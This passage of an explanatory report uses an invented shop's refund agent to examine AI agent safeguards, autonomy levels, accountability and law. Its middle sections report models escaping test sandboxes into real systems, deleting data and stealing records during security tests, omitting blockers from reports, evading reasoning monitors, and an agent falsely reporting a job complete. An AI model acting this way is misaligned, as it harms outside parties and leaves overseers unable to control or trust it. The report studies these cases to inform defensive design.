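The comparison between companies also needs some caution, because Anthropic paid for the test and published it, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by then, and the test left out the protections in both companies' own browser extensions. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack, reported by a security researcher in late August, that got past auto mode with Opus 5 about 80% of the time. The shop should therefore treat a model's resistance as one layer of protection and assume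 that an attack will sometimes succeed.

### Giving the agent less to reach

Other limits work without the agent's cooperation, because separate software enforces them. A login that can't open the customer table doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, whereas an automatic reviewer can misjudge an action. Most of these limits make the agent less useful in some way.

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. At the refund desk, the harness could issue a new login for each request, one that gives access to a single order and expires when the case closes. If the token at PocketOS had expired after Crane's work on the domains, the agent could not have used it.

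The main drawback is that somebody has to predict what the agent will need, although people often use an agent because nobody can predict its steps. The refund agent would get stuck whenever a customer had split a purchase across two orders, and an employee would have to open the second. It also couldn't notice that five customers had sent the same photograph of a cracked kettle. The shop could use ordinary software to compare the photographs and give the agent only the result, match or no match.

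The agent shouldn't choose its own access. When an employee at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to use a role with full control of the company's cloud account, and the automatic reviewer stopped it. Railway now offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and lets the user choose which projects it covers. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, so Abdelwahab's claim that this connection makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

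Removing a tool limits an agent only if no broader tool can do the same thing. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, but it could run any command on its machine, so it wiped the whole email setup, which did more damage than deleting the one email would have.

Separate test and production credentials would have protected PocketOS, even with a token lying in the wrong file, if the token on the test machine had worked only for testing. At the shop, a developer who uses a coding agent to improve the refund software should give it invented orders and a payment account with no money in it. But some faults appear only with real data, such as an address in an unusual format. For the agent to reproduce these, a person has to copy the relevant details across and remove anything private. Someone also has to move the finished change into the live system.

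These limits can be irritating, and people remove limits that irritate them, as many Claude Code users did with approval prompts. The shop should let only a manager widen the refund agent's access, and the manager should preferably avoid doing so when the queue is long.

### Making mistakes recoverable

Delayed deletion hides data for a while before destroying it. The agent remains almost as useful, because it can carry on as if the data were gone. But the shop has to pay to store data it no longer wants, and a customer who asks it to erase their address must wait until the delay ends. The shop could keep deleted records for 48 hours, as Railway does. Holding small refunds until the evening, as suggested earlier, applies the same idea to money.

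The delay must cover every way of deleting something, which Railway's originally didn't. A delay on deleting volumes also doesn't protect records that an agent erases inside a working database. In the Railway support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost data this way asked for the kind of rescue PocketOS got. The customer was told that the situations were "very different", because PocketOS had lost a whole volume.

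Independent backups cover more of these cases, as long as whatever destroys the original can't also reach the copy. This separation matters even without agents. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the data of a $124 billion Australian investment fund, which survived because it kept a backup with another company (The Pragmatic Engineer, *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra*, 2024). The refund agent's login should have no access to the shop's backups, and an employee should occasionally try to restore one.

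A nightly copy would still leave up to a day's records at risk, which for the shop is about 33 refund requests. A continuous record of changes can reduce that loss. Railway offers one that can restore a database to any moment within a set period, whereas its ordinary volume backups can restore it only to fixed times. Backups don't make the agent less useful, but they take money and effort, and restoring one can erase valid work done since. They also can't bring back a parcel or an email that has already been sent.

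### Caps, clocks and forbidden actions

Spending caps limit the total loss from many small mistakes. In the earlier example, the refund agent may pay up to $100 per order and $1,500 a day. An ordinary day brings about 30 small claims worth $1,200 in total, so the cap rarely interferes. But if a faulty batch of kettles leads to 50 valid claims in one day, the agent can pay 37 of them and the other 13 customers have to wait for an employee. This delay is reasonable because claims from a faulty batch look much like spreading fraud.

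A rate cap gives people time to react. Without one, the agent could spend the day's $1,500 in a minute. With a cap of ten refunds an hour, even $100 refunds would take at least an hour to use up the total, but customers would wait longer at busy times. Neither kind of cap would have helped PocketOS, where a single request did all the damage.

A time limit would have ended the nine-day conversation between the two agents. Such limits should cover both an agent and everything it starts. In the same study, an agent asked to watch a file started two background programs with no end point, then reported that the job was complete.

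The refund agent might get ten minutes and 60 tool calls per request. This leaves room for a long dispute of 50 calls, but some legitimate cases will run out of time, perhaps after the agent has paid a refund but before it has told the customer. The harness should pass an interrupted case to an employee with a list of the completed steps, and the payment code should block a second payment of the same refund.

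Forbidden actions are the strictest limit. Claude Code's reviewer is designed never to approve a category of actions that includes sending code or secrets to outside parties. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This is weaker than removing the agent's access, because a model still decides whether an action belongs in the category.

The shop has already forbidden its agent to send a refund to an account that didn't pay for the order. Sometimes an honest customer will have closed the card they paid with, and the agent won't be able to help, however clear the evidence. An employee can confirm the customer's identity and make the payment from a separate screen that the agent's login can't open. If such cases became common, the managers might want to relax the rule, but they would have to change the payment code themselves. The agents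 in *Agents of Chaos* could edit their own operating instructions, so anyone who persuaded an agent to do so could change its rules.

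## Do the risks grow as agents become more capable?

The shop chose its limits for its current agent. Its supplier will probably replace the model within months, and the new one will be better at refunds and perhaps also at getting round whatever blocks it. Before deciding whether to loosen its limits, the shop has to distinguish between giving an agent more control and giving the same control to a better agent, two changes that often happen together.

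### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people rise as users cede more control to an agent. They rank agents by how much of a program the model controls. The last column applies their levels to the invented shop.

| Level | What the model controls | What people still control | Example at the shop |
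|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything | Rewording an employee's reply |
| Router | Which fixed path the program follows | What happens on each path | Sorting a message into "damaged" or "late" |
| Tool call | How a function runs | Which functions run | Filling in the order number for a lookup |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when, and whether to continue | Which functions exist | Settling a complaint |
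| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, because it writes and runs new code | Nothing | Writing itself a new payment tool |

Mitchell and colleagues assess how greater autonomy affects 14 values. They conclude that the risk grows for nine, including accuracy, privacy, safety and security. For the other five, including efficiency, they expect both benefits and risks. An agent that can do more alone saves more time if it is accurate, but leaves more errors for people to find and fix if it isn't.

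The step to the top level, where an agent writes and runs its own code, matters most. Below that level, developers control the code an agent can reach, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent at the top level may open security holes that no developer foresaw, or override the limits meant to contain it. Some researchers want full autonomy because they expect artificial general intelligence to help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such a system too.

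They would still permit semi-autonomous agents, which they consider to have a better balance of benefit and risk, depending on the task and on how people oversee the agent. They ask for reliable ways to override an agent, clear boundaries, and ways to verify that it can't escape them. The refund agent would qualify, because it can use only the tools the shop has built.

The definition of full autonomy is less clear. The paper's table puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top level, which would include ordinary coding agents. But the text defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". By that definition, a coding agent in a sound sandbox is only semi-autonomous but becomes fully autonomous if it finds a way out, so its level depends partly on how capable it is.

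The argument draws on research, product marketing, surveys and news reports, and it doesn't compare accident rates at different levels. In its historical example, from 1980, computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people found the error by comparing separate warning systems. The example supports human control where people have independent evidence and examine it. The testers in Anthropic's experiment also had control, but they approved most of the dangerous commands.

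### The same limits with a better agent

Mitchell and colleagues' claim is about autonomy. It doesn't settle what happens when a more capable agent works under unchanged limits.

Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays 2% of its 900 small claims a month, at $40 each, so the shop loses $720 a month. A better model that wrongly pays only 0.5% of them cuts the loss to $180. Encouraged by the improvement, the managers then let the agent pay the ten monthly camera claims as well. At the same 0.5% error rate, these add an average loss of $100 a month, which brings the total to $280, still well below $720.

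The better model reduced the average loss, but the authority that the managers gave it increased the largest possible loss. If customers find wording that always works, and no daily cap stops the payments, the shop can now lose $56,000 in a month instead of $36,000.

### How capability could raise the risk

A more capable agent can find more ways around an obstacle, so a barrier that contains a weaker agent may not contain it. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

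METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 took part in the attack. They were apparently trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

More capable agents may also be harder to check. As obvious mistakes disappear, a larger share of those that remain will be the kind reviewers miss. The record of an agent's work can be misleading too. According to noze, METR found that 7% of the transcripts it examined from the Hugging Face incident were spoofed.

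The automation bias described earlier may then lead people to trust the agent more than the evidence justifies. People give wider access to an agent they trust, as when the shop's managers let the agent handle camera claims because it had done well on kettle claims. A weak agent doesn't get wider access in this way, because nobody wants it to handle the camera claims.

Misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its developer and user intend, can also have greater effects when the model is more capable. If training has taught agents to get good scores by any means, a weak agent might falsely report that it has finished a task, while a more capable one might alter the test that would have shown the task was unfinished.

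### How capability could lower the risk

A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes. It may also understand that "clear out the old orders" doesn't cover last week's, ask about the one detail that matters, and recognise a planted instruction.

Some of OpenAI's results support this. The company drew on the Hugging Face incident to build a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, while the newer and more capable GPT-6 Astra did so in none. In its safety findings, OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better at resisting prompt injections and less likely to take destructive actions in simulated work.

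The evidence that more capable agents ask better questions is weaker. In the *AgentAbstain* experiment described earlier, models that were better at completing tasks weren't reliably better at stopping when they should.

Good test results can also mislead if a model recognises the test. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI presents as better alignment may be a warning sign instead.

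### Four security tests that reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the models had no internet access and didn't specify which systems were off limits. However, a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left internet access open. The models also ran without the released versions' safeguards against hacking.

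| Model | What happened outside the test | How the model treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's live database | It called nearly everything a simulation |
| Internal research model | It broke into an unrelated organisation's system | It concluded that the internet was a replica, but later recognised a real company and stopped |
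| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It entered a company's system, took user data and deleted records | It recognised a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It entered an outside system and read one person's information | It treated the system as part of the exercise |

These incidents were rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. They occurred in seven runs, each lasting between about 10 and 34 hours. None of the models tried to hide what it had done or pursued a goal beyond its exercise.

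The Mythos 5 incident worries Anthropic most. During the run, the model clearly identified incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence but mostly didn't while working on the task.

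Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with changes. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger evidence of a real system made it say more often that the target might be real, from about 11% of replays to 88%. But it continued to act outside the test about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route.

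Reminders quickly lost their effect. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a message restating the limits of the task was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the message came three turns earlier. A rule at the start of the refund agent's instructions may also lose some of its effect by the fortieth step of a dispute.

For Opus 4.7, permission mattered more than whether the target was real. Evidence that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. When a notice on the company's system said that access wasn't permitted, the share of replays in which the model engaged with the system fell from about 69% to 23%. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

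Some of the models would have stopped if they could. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times. The internal research model also lost its target. When Anthropic replayed its run with a permitted way to quit, it quit every time within four turns of discovering the loss. An agent with an impossible task and no way to hand it back may keep looking for something else to do, so giving agents a way to escalate is a safeguard as well as a convenience.

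### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic's first account, published in July, described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been given false information about their surroundings, and Anthropic thought they had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones. The company was also encouraged that its most recent model had stopped on its own, which fitted the idea that more advanced models behave better.

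In September, Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. After the replays, it attributed the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. The internal research model's decision to stop, which had seemed encouraging, was probably luck, because the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

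The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* instead attributes the incidents to a problem with evaluation suppliers, rather than four separate model failures, because the same partner had built all four tests. Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. But poor isolation only explains how the models got out of the tests, not why they carried on once they had strong evidence that they were harming real companies.

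Independent findings could help settle this. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, but METR appears not to have published its conclusions yet. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a separate document for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and relied on that document alone. For now, nearly everything known about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, whose models caused them.

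### How newer models behaved in reenactments

Anthropic tested eight models in simulated versions of these situations. In the security exercise, the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Actions such as planting a malicious package or breaking into another organisation's system counted as severely harmful. The other scenario involved ordinary work, such as software engineering, that a model couldn't finish without testing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox. The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest.

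| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to cross the boundary in coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

More capable models were not consistently riskier in these tests. Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the eight, never tried to cross the boundary in the coding work, while several older models tried about half the time or more. But in the security exercise, it took severely harmful actions more often than Opus 4.6 or 4.7.

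The percentages don't show how often models would do this in normal use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the tasks had no permitted solution. In every harmful run, the model had also described its surroundings, or at least the people in them, as fake. The runs were simulations, so the model was right, and the results can't show what the newer models would do if they mistook a real situation for a fake one.

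Training seems to matter more than capability. Anthropic simulated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, and none of its eight production models carried it out. A variant of Opus 4.8 carried out the attack in 38% of runs. The company had deliberately trained this variant to cheat, using 80 of its own flawed training tasks in which cheating could earn a reward (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The variant came from the same model as the ordinary Opus 4.8, so better general ability can't explain the difference.

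Anthropic thinks the behaviour in the original incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, because users don't normally ask Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The coding results make this less reassuring, because a developer who asks an agent to finish an impossible job may create the same pressure to cross a boundary without mentioning security.

### Fewer improper actions, but less candour

Results for OpenAI's latest models are also mixed. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on testing the models, calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex reduce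 the omissions substantially.

Leaving a problem out of a report can do more harm than failing visibly. When the refund agent can't open a customer's photograph, an employee can look at it if the agent reports the problem, but has no reason to check if the agent decides the claim anyway and files a report that looks like all the others. An agent could therefore get better at avoiding forbidden actions while becoming less reliable at escalating problems.

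In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes two other findings from the system card. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Together, these findings make its good results weaker evidence of how it will behave unobserved, though they don't prove that it behaved well only because it was being tested.

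OpenAI had its own containment failure on September 20, when a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that a kill switch had also failed.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If that system fails, output from the most advanced research jobs stops too. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually try to break through the containment so that people can fix any weaknesses the models find.

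OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that its testing agents have already found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated. OpenAI also concedes that even several layers of isolation aren't guaranteed to stop a more capable model, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a Chinese news report on the rules.

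### Can designers hold autonomy fixed?

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice that designers make separately from capability. If they are right, the shop can install a better model and give it the same permissions as the old one. The shop would then make fewer mistaken refunds, and the worst case would be no worse. ExxonMobil did something similar when it kept its data-repair system under supervision, although the system could plan and complete the work itself.

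This is a good answer to anyone who thinks greater capability must bring greater autonomy, but it is less convincing as a prediction of what people will do. For example, many people switched off Claude Code's permission checks, and its default later changed from manual approval to an automatic reviewer. Each decision may have been reasonable, but both gave the agent more freedom to act alone.

Convenience also affected the design of Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one version on tasks that rewarded it for giving up when it met a legitimate obstacle. It trained a second version without those tasks and penalised it for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the range the company had seen before. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

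The company now thinks leaving out that training was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour. It says it won't accept this kind of compromise in more powerful models. In the tests available at the time, the downside looked small, while the benefit to users was obvious. Other developers can expect to face the same choice, because an agent that stops and asks is often more annoying than one that carries on.

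Competition adds to the pressure. Anthropic has acknowledged that in spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than its systems could check them. It then froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also paused some of their work after the summer and autumn incidents, so restraint is possible despite competition. But Anthropic has called for verifiable, coordinated pacing across the industry to prevent a race to the bottom, which would be less necessary if each company could easily slow down alone.

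A shop faces a milder version of this problem. If a rival refunds cameras within a minute, customers may not want to wait for an employee to open a box. The managers can still keep the rule, but they have to accept its cost every month and may never see the fraud it prevents.

### Limits that a better agent could get around

A more capable agent may gain autonomy by finding a way around the settings that limit it, even if nobody changes them. How likely this is depends on what enforces those limits.

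The Mythos 5 replays show that written instructions can quickly lose their influence. A reviewing model adds a separate judgement, but an agent may be able to mislead it. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

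Claude Code's automatic reviewer, which doesn't see the agent's reasoning, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked too much like a normal exercise, which the reviewer had instructions to allow. A reviewer at the refund desk could similarly miss a harmful payment that looks routine.

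Limits enforced by ordinary software are stronger, but recent failures show two ways they can fail. In the Claude incidents, the internet connection was open, and the models used basic techniques once they were outside. OpenAI's models got past a working barrier by finding an unknown flaw in it. Careful configuration would have prevented the first kind of failure, but the second becomes more likely as models get better at finding flaws.

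The refund agent is easier to contain than those models because it can only request a few fixed actions and can't run commands or write programs. If the payment code allows at most $100, a request for $101 fails however capable the agent is. But a more capable agent is more likely to find any way to trigger a payment that the limit doesn't cover, such as changing an order's status. It could also write a more persuasive case for a $2,000 refund, and the limit won't help if an employee approves the refund without examining the camera.

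The same limits would be much less dependable if the shop gave its agent a general-purpose computer to handle unusual cases. The agent could then write its own tools, and the shop would have to protect everything the computer could reach. It would be safer to add a fixed tool for each kind of unusual case that comes up often and leave the rest to employees.

The shop could prepare for a new model by adapting Anthropic's new rules for outside testers. Anthropic asks testers to have the model try to escape its sandbox before the real work starts, under close supervision and without internet access. It also asks them to check that each task has a permitted solution, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as factual claims that may prove false. The shop could run the new refund agent on a copy of its system with invented customers and no real money,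 and ask it to exceed its refund limit or open another customer's order. If the agent succeeds, the developers need to fix the payment code or the login before the new model handles a real claim.

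## Which tasks should stay with people even if an agent could do them?

If the shop's next refund agent passed every test and made fewer mistakes than the employees, most of the reasons for supervising it would be weaker, because they concern how likely errors are, how much harm they do and whether anyone notices them. Four other reasons depend less on the error rate. Somebody may have to answer for the decision, the law may require a person's involvement, people may need to keep the skill, and some decisions matter partly because of who makes them.

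### Someone who can answer for the decision

An employee who loses their job can ask the manager for reasons and dispute them, and the manager may face consequences if the reasons were bad. An agent can give reasons too, but they may not be the real ones, as at PocketOS, and nobody can discipline the agent. People also invent reasons afterwards, but they can be questioned under oath and punished for lying.

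A person should decide whether to dismiss an employee, because telling the employee that a system is right 99% of the time doesn't explain why they in particular have to go. A 1979 IBM training slide contained a broader rule, that a computer must never make a management decision because it can't be held accountable. That doesn't quite follow, because the people who set up the computer can answer for what it does. If a shop uses an agent to handle refunds, its managers can explain their policy, show how often the agent misapplies it and compensate a customer it treated wrongly, which is enough for most refunds.

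Keeping a person in the process doesn't guarantee accountability. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can be blamed for a failure they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogged filters that started the trouble.

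The 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona is closer to supervising an agent. The software misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days, attention moved to the safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was partly to blame, since police believed the driver had been streaming a television show. But Elish argues that the blame was out of proportion to the driver's control, because people are known to be bad at watching a machine for hours and then taking over in seconds.

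Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the manufacturer's software. The technicians couldn't see the fault, and investigators had spent months looking for the cause by the time the accidents became widely known. Elish therefore expects an operator to become a "crumple zone", taking the blame for a system's failure, when the accident has just been publicised and the operator appears to have had a chance to prevent it.

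An approval prompt creates that appearance. The shop's log would show who clicked "approve" on a fraudulent refund, but perhaps not that the employee had 30 seconds to decide and no photograph of the camera. Because approval often fails as a check, the shop should hold employees responsible only for what they had the time, information and authority to judge. Managers should be responsible for the approval screen, the workload and the agent's limits.

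### What the law requires

European law requires human involvement in some automated decisions, but the main rule in the EU's AI Act doesn't apply yet. Article 14 of the Act covers only "high-risk" systems. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
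- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

Organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

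The dates changed in July 2026, when an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new date for systems in listed areas such as employment and education as 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. Ordinary shop refunds are in neither group, but medical devices are in the second, as the law firm Reed Smith confirms.

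Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The exceptions are narrower for sensitive data such as health records.

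A company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a person who approves everything. Under guidance from European regulators, the person must be able to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a digital rights campaign group, objected that this would replace a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise between member states had dropped the change. According to the group's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), the wider bill was still before the Council and Parliament in July 2026, so the existing article still applied.

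Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, published by IMDA in January 2026, recommends that organisations make people "meaningfully accountable" by allocating responsibility among suppliers, managers and users, and by requiring human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions. It also recommends checking whether that approval works, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act leaves largely implicit.

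### Who pays when an automated system is wrong

The best-known case on liability concerns a refund. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Air Canada's website chatbot told Moffatt that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. According to another page of the website, the airline didn't accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the claim.

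In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

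The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But later rulings have mostly gone the same way. In May 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for AI-generated summaries that falsely linked a publisher to scams. According to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026), the court reasoned that the summaries made claims found in none of the cited pages, so Google was responsible for them as its own statements. The court also rejected the defence that users should have checked. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was preparing an appeal. Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have accepted similar liability under other branches of German law, and Germany's highest civil court may consider the question in an appeal from Hamm.

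Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule has applied since January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it.

Britain's consumer regulator, the CMA, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an agent as they are for an employee, even if another company supplied it. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. For refunds, the CMA wants someone with suitable experience to review the agent's exchanges with customers regularly and check that its decisions reflect customers' legal rights, which allows the agent to decide individual cases.

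These rules make the shop pay for its agent's mistakes, which gives it a reason to supervise the agent well. But they don't give the customer a person who can explain a particular decision, so liability solves only part of the accountability problem.

### Whether people lose the skill

People who delegate a task may become worse at doing it, and then at judging whether the agent has done it properly. Elish describes a possible case in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane themselves. When the plane then stalled, one pilot kept pulling the nose up instead of lowering it to recover. The two younger pilots had mostly flown highly automated aircraft, where they spent more time monitoring than flying. Confusing alarms and poor cockpit design also contributed, so we can't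 tell from the crash how much lost skill mattered.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

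These were experienced doctors, and a fall of about a fifth within months is worrying. But the study didn't randomise doctors' exposure to AI. The patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods, and nobody has shown that the effect lasts.

The evidence on beginners includes a randomised trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), in which 52 programmers were asked to learn an unfamiliar Python library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished only slightly faster, and that difference could have been due to chance. The assistant worked through a chat window, so the trial doesn't measure the effect of handing whole tasks to an agent. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score higher than those who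 had it write everything, but they chose how to use it, so their choice may not be what caused the difference.

The design of the tool also mattered in a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students, which Bastani and colleagues (2025) describe in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

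Losing a skill matters when people still need it to check the agent, take over from it or train their successors. It matters less in cases like long division, where few people mind that calculators have made them slower. Beginners did worst in the experiment with hidden defects described earlier, so a company that stops training programmers may eventually have nobody who can review its agents' code.

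The need to maintain people's skills is a reason for them to keep doing some of a task, rather than all of it. If a hospital ward discharges 200 patients a month and has ten doctors, each doctor could plan two discharges a month without seeing the agent's proposal, and the agent could prepare the other 180. Nobody has established how much practice is enough, so the ward would have to test its doctors from time to time.

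### Decisions that should be a person's own

In *The Significance of Choice* (1988), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would be more likely to get what she wants if she chose it. The present means something because it reflects his thoughts and feelings about her, which it couldn't do if someone else chose it, even if they chose better. Scanlon adds that choosing can also show that a person is a competent adult, so taking the choice away may be insulting even if the result is better.

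If a shop sends a customer a cracked kettle, an automatic apology is fine, because the customer mostly wants the $40 back. But if a manager's carelessness exposed the customer's address, an apology the manager neither wrote nor read means very little, even if it is well worded. A vote should express the voter's own judgement, even if an agent could better predict which party would serve the voter's interests. Facing the other person is part of what someone owes them when ending a long relationship, and using an agent avoids it.

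In *The Interposition Problem*, Valente (2026), a contributor to the European Commission's Futurium discussion forum, proposes turning this idea into law. The proposal is Valente's own, not the Commission's. Valente starts with a user who tells an agent to "handle my inbox". The agent sorts messages and drafts replies, then commits the user to a meeting or a public position. The user authorised the agent but didn't decide to make that commitment.

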